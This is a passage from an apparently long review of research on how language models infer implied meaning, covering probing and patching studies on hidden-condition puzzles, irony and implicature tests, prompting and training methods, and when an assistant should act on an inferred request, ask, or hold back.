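| Knowledge | A probe tells Active from Removed prompts with over 80% accuracy | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Symmetry | The probe's accuracy on the two kinds of prompt differs by at most 5 points | 1.1 | 2.4 |
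| Routing | The probe's score predicts how strongly the model favours the right answer, with a rank correlation of at least 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Repair | A hidden state from the Explicit prompt raises the right answer by over 1 nat in Active prompts and moves Removed ones by at most 1 nat | +6.38 and −0.84 | −0.07 and +0.03 |

The repair test uses activation patching, which replaces a hidden state from one prompt with the corresponding state from another. The researchers first ran the Explicit prompt and saved the last token's hidden state at the layer where the probe worked best. Then they ran the Active prompt, overwrote its last token's state at that layer with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish. Finally they compared the gap between the two answers before and after:

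g = ln p(right answer) − ln p(tempting answer)

In Qwen3-14B, the average gap rose from 1.40 to 7.78 nats. For a prompt with the average gap, that would raise the chance of the right answer over the tempting one from 80 per cent to over 99.9 per cent. The same operation had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B.

Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that the models represent the condition but often fail to route it into the decision. They define this problem as passing every test except routing, and Qwen3-14B fits that definition. GPT-OSS-20B doesn't, because it also fails the repair test, yet they call it the textbook case. They also extend the diagnosis to the seven over-applying models, none of which they probed or patched.

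### What the probe may have learned

The knowledge test works only if the probe detects the condition rather than the wording. Li, Krishnan and Padman drew their scenarios from the older benchmark. If they also kept its Removed prompts, only about 4 in 100 pairs would meet the later standard for a minimal edit, so the probe could have learned from many other differences. They tested it on scenarios that weren't in its training data, so it couldn't succeed simply by memorising "gift card", but it could have learned that Removed prompts tend to mention collecting or buying things, or to be longer or shorter.

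The paper reports no bag-of-words baseline, but the results by layer suggest that wording alone accounts for much of the probe's accuracy in GPT-OSS-20B, which was already 82 per cent at layer 2 and 87.5 per cent at layer 4, against a peak of 88. In Qwen3-14B, accuracy rose from 77 per cent at layer 2 to 94.5 at layer 27, so that probe may have detected something less superficial than wording, though related words could produce a similar rise. The symmetry test doesn't settle this, because a probe that relies on wording would also do about equally well on both kinds of prompt.

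The routing test has a different problem, which is that a model could use the condition perfectly and still fail. Such a model would strongly favour the right answer in both versions, driving for the wash and walking for the gift card, while the probe's score would be high for the wash and low for the gift card. The correlation between the probe's score and the right answer's lead could then be close to zero. If the researchers used only Active prompts, the condition applied in all of them, which leaves little variation for the probe's score to predict. A low correlation is therefore poor evidence that the model isn't using the information the probe detects.

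### What patching one layer can show

Patching is better evidence than a correlation. In Qwen3-14B, it shows that something in the last token's state at layer 27 is enough to change the answer. But the researchers replaced the whole state, which may already contain the answer "drive" by that layer. If so, the patch would transfer the model's answer to the Explicit prompt, and would be weak evidence about whether the model had encoded the condition in the Active prompt.

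The result for Removed prompts is also odd. If the transplanted state means "the car has to be there", inserting it into the gift-card prompt should push the model strongly towards driving, but the gap in favour of the right answer shrank by only 0.84 nats. The researchers count this as a success, since a repair shouldn't damage other answers. However, it suggests that the state doesn't simply carry the condition. Later layers can still draw on the earlier words of the prompt, and may combine them with the state. The drop isn't negligible, though, since for a prompt with the average gap it lowers the chance of the right answer from 84 to 69 per cent.

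The null result in GPT-OSS-20B is even harder to interpret. This model normally writes out its reasoning before answering, so it may not have reached a decision by the end of the prompt, where the researchers measured it. Its average gap there for Removed prompts was 0.05 nats, or roughly even odds, although its written answers to them were right 87 per cent of the time. The researchers also don't report the gap for the unpatched Explicit prompt, and if that was small too, there was little preference for patching to transfer.

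Li, Krishnan and Padman acknowledge that patching several layers might work where one fails. They also mention a control with shuffled donor prompts but give no results for it. A donor from another scenario that has a hidden condition but calls for a different action would help separate the condition from the answer. It would also help to remove the probe's direction, as Harding's criterion for use requires, and see whether the model starts recommending walking.

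### Do prompts and longer reasoning make things worse?

The follow-up also tested four instructions on ten models: to think step by step, to list the conditions for the goal, to break the goal into steps, or to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was missing. On average, the instructions improved Active answers by 1 to 4 points and worsened Removed answers by 42 to 48 points. Li, Krishnan and Padman argue that every instruction makes the model mention the condition whether or not it applies, and that the model then tends to give the cautious answer.

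They found the same pattern when they gave four models between 256 and 16,384 tokens for reasoning. Accuracy on Removed prompts was 22 per cent or lower at every setting, and extra tokens made little difference.

These results are doubtful. DeepSeek-R1 has no setting for the amount of reasoning, so the requested budgets had no effect on it. Yet its accuracy on Removed prompts fell from 76 per cent in the main experiment to between 17 and 20 per cent in this one, so something other than the reasoning budget must have changed. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 also include an impossible accuracy of −2 per cent.

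The test for whether a model mentioned the condition is also very loose. An answer counts as mentioning it if the answer shares two content words with its description, so an answer about a gift card could qualify just by containing "car" and "wash".

The newer pairs from Li, Zhang and colleagues allow a direct comparison because four of the models received similar instructions in both studies. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost on Removed prompts; negative numbers are gains.

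| Model | Step by step, follow-up | Step by step, newer pairs | Listing conditions, follow-up | Listing conditions, newer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.4 | 1.3 | 35.1 | −2.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.9 | 1.3 | 53.4 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.8 | 0.3 | 44.7 | 4.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.7 | −0.5 | 54.4 | −1.3 |

Different scenarios could explain part of this, but probably not all of it. When Li, Zhang and colleagues told models to list the conditions on the older benchmark, GPT-5.4 improved by 12 points on Removed prompts and Llama 4 Scout by 30. Llama's overall score rose from 51 to 58 per cent, even though it did 10 points worse on the Active prompts the instruction was meant to help with.

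Grading errors are one possible explanation. Li, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to grade answers to the newer pairs, and when they told it about the hidden condition, it marked 95 of 96 correct Removed answers as wrong. Without that information, it made no errors. Li, Krishnan and Padman also used a model grader. If it received the wrong condition in some runs but not in the main experiment, the results would look much like theirs.

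One instruction did cause serious over-application on the newer pairs. Asking DeepSeek-R1 to imagine that the most prominent resource was missing raised its rate by 31 points. Only one of the other 12 combinations of model and instruction reliably improved how well the model told the two versions apart, and the improvement was small.

### Knowing the condition and using it

The behavioural evidence that models have knowledge they don't use is stronger than the evidence from hidden states. On the older benchmark, slight hints such as emphasising "my car" raised accuracy by 15 points on average, and these hints can't have taught the models what a car wash is. *BrainBench* (2026), where models averaged 40 per cent on similar puzzles, also attributes errors to a failure to apply known facts. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car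 wash question correctly in all 100 trials with a short structured prompt, but in at most 30 per cent of trials when the same text was part of a longer prompt.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and included numbers that could prompt a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the trap most often, 54.8 per cent of the time, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5 per cent. Wu and colleagues selected requests that made a strong model fail, so the results don't measure how often models fail on everyday requests. Every request was also a trap, so a model could score well by objecting to everything.

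Some models recognised the problem but complied anyway. When Wu and colleagues asked four of them about the same facts without the task, the models answered correctly in over 90 per cent of those cases. This is unsurprising, because they had already recognised the problem once. Wu and colleagues also report that GLM-5.1 complied 86 per cent of the time after recognising the problem, but that figure excludes cases where it recognised the problem and refused. Including them lowers it to about 56 per cent.

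Language models can also fail when the condition is stated. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), four models got between 4 and 36 per cent of 500 everyday questions wrong, even though the questions explicitly included the deciding condition.

On the newer pairs, some models had almost stopped missing conditions by July 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every scenario of the car-wash type right, while GPT-5.4 got 47 per cent and Llama 4 Scout got 28 per cent. Over-application, where a model applies a condition that is absent, was more persistent. The best model on this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro, did this 12 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for the human raters. Those raters' agreement had also determined which scenarios stayed in the test. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) found a related error in planning tasks. Two open models, asked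 to work out a person's hidden goals, added goals the person didn't have in 16 to 53 per cent of their answers.

The newest models still do considerably worse when they aren't given the requirements. On the agent tasks in *FDE-Gym* (October 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.82 with the rules and 0.62 without them, and GPT-6 Astra fell from 0.73 to 0.39. But those agents had to discover rules specific to a project, whereas anyone who knows what a car wash does can work out that the car has to be there.

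## Prompting and training a model to act on implied meaning

The two main ways to help a model that takes too many remarks literally are to explain implied meaning in the prompt and to train the model on examples of it. Both usually raise scores on tests of irony and hints. But those scores would also rise if the model became more likely to read any remark as nonliteral, and it would then misread sincere remarks more often.

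### Telling better inference from a change of bias

Suppose a researcher tests a model on remarks like Simon's compliment about Lara's dress, each in an ironic and a sincere version. With the original prompt, the model correctly interprets 60 per cent of the ironic remarks and 90 per cent of the sincere ones. With a new prompt, it correctly interprets 80 per cent of the ironic remarks. Whether it has become better at recognising irony depends on how many of the sincere remarks it still interprets correctly.

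Laubrock's distinction between sensitivity and criterion is useful here. Let H be the share of ironic remarks that the model reads as ironic, and F the share of sincere remarks that it reads as ironic. The standard formulas are:

Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Criterion: c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means the model separates the two kinds of remark better. A lower c means it calls a remark ironic on less evidence.

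| | Ironic remarks right | Sincere remarks right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 60% | 90% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| New prompt, if only the bias changed | 80% | 76% | 1.55 | −0.07 |
| New prompt, if inference improved | 80% | 90% | 2.12 | 0.22 |

In the second row, the model gains 20 points on irony but barely improves at telling irony from sincerity. Its average across both kinds of remark still rises from 75 to 78 per cent, so even a balanced test can mislead if the researcher reports only the average. This model would make more mistakes than before in a conversation where fewer than about 41 per cent of the remarks are ironic.

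Studies of prompting and training rarely include sincere remarks, which have no hidden meaning. One exception is *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression alternatives*, which replaces a single prompt with a program. In this program, a language model generates interpretations and judges which of Grice's maxims the speaker may have broken, and fixed rules combine its answers. Each situation comes with five remarks, one of which breaks no maxim, so a method that found a hidden meaning in every remark would get that one wrong.

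### Explaining pragmatic theory in the prompt

Sato and colleagues tried explaining pragmatics to the model. They summarised Grice's theory in one prompt and *relevance theory* in another. In relevance theory, Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson argue that hearers look for an interpretation informative enough to justify the effort of working it out. In both prompts, the researchers told the model to reason along these lines before answering. For comparison, they asked only for the answer in one prompt and asked the model to think step by step in another.

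The largest gains were on irony. These are the percentages of ironic items that each model got right:

| Model | Plain | Step by step | Gricean summary | Relevance summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69 | 86 | 92 | 92 |
| Phi-4 | 74 | 67 | 90 | 84 |
| GPT-4o mini | 55 | 66 | 73 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64 | 56 | 72 | 68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47 | 51 | 70 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40 | 44 | 55 | 51 |

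The step-by-step prompt is the fairer comparison because it also makes the model write out its thinking. The Gricean summary beat it by 6 to 23 points, with the smallest gain for GPT-4o and the largest for Phi-4.

Results on the other tasks were more mixed. This table shows how many points each model gained or lost with the Gricean summary, compared with the plain prompt:

| Model | Indirect requests | Metaphor | Broken maxims | Polite lies |
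|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +2 | +8 | +13 | 0 |
| Phi-4 | +10 | +7 | +8 | +5 |
| GPT-4o mini | +5 | +2 | +12 | −2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +14 | +9 | +2 | +4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2 | +3 | −1 | −11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +12 | +9 | −3 | −10 |

The two smallest open models did much worse on polite lies. Grice's theory assumes that speakers cooperate, which a liar only pretends to do, so the summary may have misled them. But step-by-step reasoning also lowered these models' scores by 7 and 4 points, so the theory is probably not the only cause. Oddly, explaining the maxims didn't help either model with remarks that break them.

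The test has 520 questions, but these seem to be 104 scenarios with the answer options in five different orders, so the results are less certain than they would be with 520 different scenarios.

Sato and colleagues also tested whether any theory would help, using real but irrelevant ones, such as graph theory, and invented ones, such as a "distance-primacy" theory on which anything said within 50 centimetres is a command. None worked as well as the full summaries of Grice or relevance theory. But when the prompt only named a theory without explaining it, GPT-4o scored almost the same overall with the invented distance theory (90.0 per cent) as with Grice's (90.2). With graph theory it scored 84.0, about the same as with the plain prompt.

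The invented theory's name includes the word "pragmatic", which may be enough to suggest that the answer isn't literal. The Gricean summary contains a more direct hint, that when words and maxims clash, the speaker "must mean something more or different than the literal meaning". The literal option is wrong in all five tasks, and the tasks include no sincere remarks, so hinting that the answer isn't literal could by itself raise the scores.

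Cao and colleagues didn't include matched sincere remarks either, but the wrong answers they recorded give some indirect evidence. When prompts asked about the speaker's intentions or state of mind, average accuracy on the short English scenarios rose from 73.5 to 76.2 per cent, and the literal share of errors fell from 79 to 73 per cent. Multiplying the shares by the error rates suggests that literal errors fell by about 3.5 points while other errors rose by nearly 1, so some of the answers that stopped being literal were still wrong. On the English television dialogue, both kinds of error fell slightly, which is a better sign.

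The most effective wording asked what the speaker meant "beyond the literal meaning", which again reveals that the answer isn't literal. Step-by-step prompts instead slightly raised the share of errors that were literal readings. The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, did a little worse with either kind of prompt.

Prompts can also discourage models from reading too much into a remark, which was a common mistake on DRInQ. Arai and Ren tried three prompts: one warned against going beyond what the context supports, one warned against assuming hostility, and one described how a cooperative listener would reason. Prompting raised GPT-5 Nano's accuracy on the full set from 41 to 73 per cent and GPT-5 Mini's from 71 to 81, but hardly affected larger models. The first two prompts helped about equally although they target different mistakes, so part of the gain may have come from making the task clearer.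 A model could not do well on DRInQ just by choosing non-literal answers more often, because most of the wrong options are non-literal too.

### What each stage of training adds

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant in two stages. In *instruction tuning*, the model learns from requests paired with good answers. In *preference training*, it learns from pairs of answers in which people or another model have chosen the one they prefer. Ruis and colleagues had found that instruction tuning helps with implicature, but the developers of the best models they tested had not disclosed how they trained them. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead used open models whose developers had released a version from each stage.

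The ALTPRAG dataset is based on the idea that a speaker's choice of words makes sense only when compared with what they could have said instead. Each item has two replies to the same remark. For example, when one colleague asks another "Are you going to the gym?", one reply is "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up," and the other is "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both mean yes, but the second is a joke that suggests familiarity. The model has to explain what the speaker intends with one reply and why they might prefer it to the other.

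GPT-4o wrote the replies and reference explanations, and three of the researchers kept 650 of the 1,298 items. GPT-4.1 then scored the models' explanations out of ten and compared explanations from different stages of the same model. The table shows how often it judged the later version's explanation better.

| Model | Instruction-tuned against base | Preference-trained against instruction-tuned |
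|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 73% | 80% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 72% | 77% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 43% | 92% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 68% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 90% |

Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters already scored about 6 out of 10, and most preference-trained models scored 8 or more. The exception was OLMo-2 32B, whose instruction-tuned version lost to its base model more often than it won.

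Preference training also teaches models to write answers that judges like, so these results don't show that it improved the models' grasp of intent. GPT-4.1 may have rewarded clearer or fuller explanations of the same understanding. Human raters mostly agreed with its choices, but they may also prefer such explanations.

A test with short answers depends less on writing style. Yu and colleagues gave newer base models the yes/no test from Ruis and colleagues. OLMo-2 7B scored 72 per cent and OLMo-2 32B scored 76 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for GPT-3. The newer models may have seen some of the items in training. Still, the result fits Kwon's finding that a probe can decode a sender's intent from base models. Preference training may therefore mostly help models express what they had already learned.

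ALTPRAG could be used to check whether a model has merely become more prone to infer hidden meanings. Its reference explanations indicate whether each reply breaks a maxim, and some replies, like the first one about the gym, are direct. A model with this bias would start to find hidden meanings in those replies too. Yu and colleagues report only combined scores.

### Training on written reasoning

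*Understand the Implication* (Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025) trained models to explain an indirect reply before saying whether it means yes or no. The researchers built a dataset of about 66,200 examples, each with a question, a reply, the right answer and short reasoning for that answer. GPT-4o mini wrote the reasoning but usually argued for the right answer even when told to defend the wrong one, so a linguist wrote 50 templates of mistaken reasoning for the wrong answers.

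The researchers compared instruction-style training on the good examples alone with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a common method of preference training that uses both good and bad ones:

Change for an answer: r = ln(p_new / p_old)

Loss: −ln σ(β · [r_good − r_bad])

Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the model gives the answer before and after training. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. At the start, p_new equals p_old and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to 0.41 when β is 0.5.

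The table shows average F1 scores. The F1 score for an answer combines how often the model is right when it gives that answer with how often it gives that answer when it should.

| Model | Untrained | Good examples, answers only | Good examples, with reasoning | DPO, answers only | DPO, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57 | 45 | 82 | 68 | 82 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 71 | 71 | 78 | 81 | 82 |
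| Gemma 2 2B | 70 | 82 | 93 | 89 | 84 |

Adding reasoning improved the scores by 11 points on average. More than half of that gain comes from one comparison, in which Llama with reasoning scored 37.5 points higher than Llama trained only on answers, which did worse than the untrained model. Gemma's result is more impressive because Gemma with reasoning matched an untrained Llama 3.1 70B, which is about 35 times its size.

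Reasoning helped less with DPO, and Gemma lost 4 points. Sravanthi and colleagues suggest that Gemma's earlier training hadn't included DPO, and that DPO limits how far a model can change. The templates may also have contributed, because a model can lower the loss by learning to avoid their phrasing, without reasoning any better.

In another experiment, the researchers swapped the good and bad reasoning. F1 fell as low as 2 for models trained in the instruction style, far below the score from guessing, so the benefit depends on the content of the reasoning, not just on writing more text. Even with good training data, the reasoning was correct in 29 per cent of Gemma's wrong answers. For example, it worked out that someone with "a number of things to do this weekend" has plans, then answered that they don't.

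Sravanthi and colleagues also tested Gemma on tasks it hadn't been trained on. On presupposition, F1 rose from 17 before training to 44 after training on reasoning, compared with 19 after training on answers alone. But the untrained model seems to have given the same answer nearly every time. Its accuracy, averaged over the possible answers, was 51 per cent, and training on reasoning raised this to only 58. If the test has two possible answers, as these figures suggest, guessing would give 50. Most of the rise in F1 therefore reflects a change in how often Gemma gave each answer.

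The evidence is better for the reference task, which tests whether a model can tell what a word refers to in a given situation. F1 rose from 16 to 69, and average accuracy rose from 26 to 70 per cent. Gemma scored only 4 after training on answers alone, perhaps because it had learned to reply "yes" or "no" to everything, so the 65-point advantage of reasoning over answers alone is probably inflated.

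In *PragReST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) later tried to reproduce the benefit by adapting the method to Qwen3 8B, but had less success. The model's score on the yes/no implicature test rose from 80 to 83 per cent, but its PragMega score fell from 73 to 70. They point out that the training data included variants of the yes/no test.

In Park and colleagues' method, a model writes its own training questions and discards the weaker half. It answers the rest with an instruction to consider what else the speaker could have said, and learns to reason this way without being told to. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that the original model judges correct. The method raised Qwen3 14B's average accuracy across three tests by 5.5 points. The same training without the instruction to consider alternatives raised it by 3 points, so a little over half of the gain came from practising on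 self-written questions.

On PragMega, literal errors fell from 30 to 15, but unsupported inferences, where the model reads in something the context doesn't justify, didn't fall. Either a shift in bias or better inference that helps only with missed meanings could produce this pattern. PragMega gives models little opportunity to over-read, so Park and colleagues would need matched literal items to tell which. Sravanthi and colleagues' main test has a similar gap, because all the replies are indirect. It does include both replies that mean yes and replies that mean no, so a lean towards either answer wouldn't help.

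### Whether preference training makes models more literal

No 2026 study seems to measure how literally a model interprets language before and after preference training. A direct test would give both versions the same pairs of ironic and sincere remarks and compare their d′ and c, much as Laubrock compared base and further-trained models on the same texts.

The closest results are mixed. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3 on human-labelled questions about social situations, using an earlier form of preference training. PragMega scores fell from 73 to 67 per cent for the 8B model and from 82 to 78 per cent for the 14B model, while scores on the yes/no test hardly changed. The answers may have become more literal, but the overall scores can't show this. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that base models predicted people's behaviour better than their further-trained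 versions did in almost every comparison. A further-trained model could differ from people by being too literal or by being too ready to find hidden meanings.

*Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) applied preference training to models that give instructions in a building task. The training made little difference when GPT-5.4-mini was the builder, since that model could already work out what unclear instructions meant. The effect was larger with GPT-4.1-mini as the builder, but GPT-4.1-mini had also generated the training data, so the trained models may partly have learned to phrase instructions the way it does.

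## Inferring what users want: when to act, ask or hold back

Most tests of implied meaning end when the model picks an interpretation. An assistant that can send emails or make bookings also has to decide what to do, and some of its mistakes are hard to undo.

Suppose Esther is holding her party at a restaurant and tells her assistant, "Juan has to work on Friday. Could you check the booking?" The right response depends on several things that are easy to confuse.

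| | In Esther's case | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Stated request | Check the booking | Her words |
| Goal | A table for seven instead of eight | Her reason for mentioning Juan |
| Standing preference | She would rather keep a window table than save money | Her earlier bookings |
| Permission | Whether the assistant may change the booking | What she has authorised |

The goal is much like an implicature, because Esther probably expects the assistant to see why she mentioned Juan. If the restaurant offers a smaller table at the back, the assistant also needs to know that she likes window tables, though she isn't trying to convey that preference.

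Knowing what a user wants doesn't give an assistant permission to act on it. An assistant could be certain that Esther wants a table for seven without knowing whether it may change her booking, which might cost her a deposit. People can imply permission. When Esther asked to use Juan's stapler and he gave her the key to his office, he meant her to understand that she could go in. But if an assistant merely predicts that Esther would be pleased with a new booking, she hasn't implied that it may make the change.

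### Information, guidance or sympathy

In an ordinary chat, a model can act only by replying, so it mainly has to work out what kind of reply the user wants. In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) sort messages into three classes by what a cooperative assistant should do first. Someone who writes "I keep hearing about X and I do not get it" wants information. A user who writes "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing" hasn't asked for anything but implies that they want guidance. "I feel so relieved today" expresses a feeling, which the reply should acknowledge first.

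Many messages do more than one of these things. "Why does this always happen to me?" is worded as a request for information, but Hota and Jokinen classify it as expressive unless the user clearly wants a technical explanation.

They wrote 30 messages, ten for each class, and asked 51 people to sort them using short definitions. On a typical message, 72 per cent of people chose the most common class, but the figure ranged from 43 to 100 per cent. GPT-4o matched the most common human choice on 26 messages, GPT-4 on 22, Mistral 7B on 16 and Llama 2 on 15. GPT-3.5 matched it on 10, no better than guessing. These models are old, and the scoring treats every message as having one right answer, even the one that split people most.

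Hota and Jokinen then had five models reply to each message, with and without a short definition of the message's class. Eighty-four people rated samples of the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows how much higher they rated the replies written with the definition.

| What the user wants | Gain in relevance | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Guidance | 0.25 | 0.40 |
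| Acknowledgement of a feeling | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The gains for information were not statistically significant on their own. But the differences between the classes weren't significant either, so the study doesn't show that the definitions help more with feelings than with information.

The prompt gave the model the class, so the ratings show how well it can use an intent that someone else has identified. Kwon's explicit prompts about people sharing finished projects had a similar effect. Hota and Jokinen accept this limit and present their method as a way to improve replies, not as a test of unaided inference. They had no control prompt of similar length, such as a definition of the wrong class, to check whether the gain came from having more instructions.

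In a final experiment, 29 people compared ten pairs of replies and chose the reply written with the definition 67.6 per cent of the time. Hota and Jokinen had picked pairs whose earlier ratings differed by more than two points, so the figure doesn't estimate how often users would prefer such replies in general.

### Preferences the user has not mentioned

A request can also reveal what the user would want next time. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) consider someone who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also the most expensive. The wording suggests that the airline mattered more than the price, but a system that looks only at the choice might conclude that this person likes expensive flights.

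Lin and colleagues turn this idea into an extension of the Rational Speech Act model. The listener now infers the speaker's preferences, written θ, from the utterance u:

Value of a flight: r = θ · φ

Speaker: S(u | θ) = α · P_action(u | θ) + (1 − α) · P_reward(u | θ)

Listener: L(θ | u) ∝ S(u | θ) · P(θ)

Here φ lists eight features of a flight, such as its airline, price and number of stops, and θ records how much the person likes or dislikes each one. P_action is the chance that someone would say u if they cared only about getting the right flight today. P_reward is the chance that they would say it if they only wanted to describe their tastes. α sets the balance between these two aims, a different role from the one it has in the earlier equations.

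Suppose the user likes either JetBlue or expensive flights, with equal probability. Both kinds of user would choose this flight, and "the JetBlue flight" and "the expensive flight" identify it equally well, so P_action is 0.5 either way. Someone describing their tastes would say "JetBlue" 90 per cent of the time if they liked the airline and 10 per cent if they liked high prices. With α at 0.5, the speaker says "the JetBlue flight" with probability 0.7 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. The listener therefore becomes 70 per cent sure that the user likes JetBlue. A second booking like this one raises that to 84 per cent.

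To test the model, Lin and colleagues paired up online workers for a booking game. One player received random preferences and described the flight they wanted, and the other tried to book it. The researchers then checked how often each version of their model picked the best flight for the first player from new sets of three.

| What the model used | Correct on new flights |
|---|---|
| The chosen flight only | 52.8% |
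| The wording only | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |
| For comparison: exact knowledge of three of the eight preferences | 60.2% |

Guessing would give 33 per cent. Most of what the model learned came from the wording, and the choice of flight added only 1.3 points on average. The choice helped more in longer games, because players kept mentioning the same few features while each new choice gave some evidence about all eight features.

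These results come from the 91 games in which the players communicated best, so ordinary users might be harder to read. But the players' preferences were random, and some had to pretend to like high prices. Lin and colleagues point out that a system for real travellers could start by assuming that people prefer cheap flights.

They also identify a problem that more data may not solve. Someone who says "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue, or may only be saying which flight they mean. If the assistant wrongly concludes the user likes JetBlue, it will repeat the mistake on later bookings, and the user may never find out why.

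People also reveal preferences when they correct a machine. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) uses remarks such as "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen", said to a robot that has gone to charge in the wrong room. The method links the feeling in a remark to features of the robot's behavior, so a complaint about the kitchen lowers the value it assigns to being there.

Both systems were built for one narrow task. Current language models encode far more information about what people tend to want, but this can lead them to infer too much, as the two open models in *Do You Even Know What I Want?* did with people's hidden goals.

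### Weighing an action against a question

In the restaurant example, Esther's assistant has three options. It can do only what she literally asked and report the booking details. It can act on what she seems to have implied and change the table to seven. Or it can ask her whether to make the change.

Each option has a cost. If Esther wanted the table changed and the assistant only reports the details, she has to ask again, which costs 1. If she didn't want it changed and the assistant changes it, she may lose a seat that she meant to offer someone else, which costs 5. A question interrupts her and costs 0.5. Let p be the assistant's confidence that she wants the change:

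Expected cost of the literal action: p × 1

Expected cost of the inferred action: (1 − p) × 5

Cost of asking: 0.5

| Confidence in the implied reading | Literal action | Inferred action | Asking | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | 3.00 | 0.50 | Literal action |
| 80% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Asking |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Inferred action |

At 80 per cent, the assistant is probably right about what Esther wants, but it should still ask. With these penalties, it should take the literal action below 50 per cent, ask between 50 and 90, and act on the implied reading above 90.

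More generally, if missing the implied meaning costs M, a wrong inferred action costs W and a question costs A, asking is best when:

A / M < p < 1 − A / W

The upper limit depends on how bad the wrong action would be. If a wrong change would lose the whole booking and do 50 units of harm, the assistant should ask unless it is more than 99 per cent sure. If Esther could easily reverse the change, so that a mistake did only 1 unit of harm, both limits would be 50 per cent and asking would never be the best option. An assistant can therefore often avoid asking by finding a way to act that is easy to undo.

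The calculation assumes that the assistant's confidence is accurate. An assistant that reports 95 per cent confidence but is right only 80 per cent of the time will act on its inference at an average cost of 1, twice the cost of asking. The calculation also assumes that a question always gets a useful answer. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) warns that people who receive too many trivial requests for confirmation may start approving everything. Questions would then interrupt users without preventing mistakes.

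Some of the options in the table can also be combined. The assistant could reply, "It's for eight people at seven o'clock. Shall I make it seven people?" This does what Esther asked and checks the implied reading in the same message. A reply like this is probably best in most cases like hers.

### Whom to ask

Bila and colleagues tested whether models ask questions sensibly when asking carries a penalty. In their benchmark, Build What I Mean, released in March 2026, a model follows instructions to build structures from coloured blocks. Some instructions leave out a colour or a number. For example, a speaker asks for a stack of three green blocks, then for "a yellow stack" beside it. A listener would naturally infer that the yellow stack should also have three blocks.

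One speaker, Pia, leaves something out only when this kind of inference gives the right answer. The other, Lisa, also gives 12 incomplete instructions, but the inference is right for only 4 of them. Both are reliable when they give full details. After each structure, the model is told what the speaker intended, so it can work out which speaker to trust.

In a first experiment without questions, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 rated how sure they were of each structure, from 1 to 4. On incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1's ratings were 0.6 points lower for Lisa than for Pia, and Gemini's were 0.28 lower. Claude's were only 0.1 lower, and it made the natural inference equally often for both speakers. None of the models became less sure when Lisa gave full details, so GPT-5.1 and Gemini had learned to lower their ratings only for what she left unsaid.

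In the second experiment, a correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and the model could ask one question per structure, which lost it 5. If the chance of guessing correctly is p, a guess earns 20p − 10 points on average, while a question followed by a correct structure earns 5. Asking therefore earns more on average whenever p is below 75 per cent. For Pia's incomplete instructions, p is 100 per cent for a model that has worked out what she means, so it should never ask. For Lisa's, p is 33 per cent and a guess loses 3.3 points on average, so the model should always ask.

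The first three rows below show what the models did in each session of 40 instructions. The other rows show simple strategies carried out without building errors. All scores follow from the payoffs.

| Builder | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |
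| Never asks, always makes the natural inference | 0 | 0 | 80% | 240 |
| Asks about every incomplete instruction | 12 | 12 | 100% | 280 |
| Asks only Lisa | 0 | 12 | 100% | 340 |

All three models scored lower than a builder that never asked questions and never learned anything about the speakers. Gemini got more structures right than GPT-5.1 but scored fewer points, because it lost points by asking almost 12 questions of a speaker it could have trusted. GPT-5.1's ratings showed the most distrust of Lisa, yet it never asked her anything.

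Bila and colleagues conclude that models detect an unreliable speaker but don't use this information when they act. That describes GPT-5.1 and Gemini fairly well. Claude hardly distinguished the speakers in its ratings, so its similar treatment of them in the second experiment can be explained without assuming that it detected unreliability and failed to use it.

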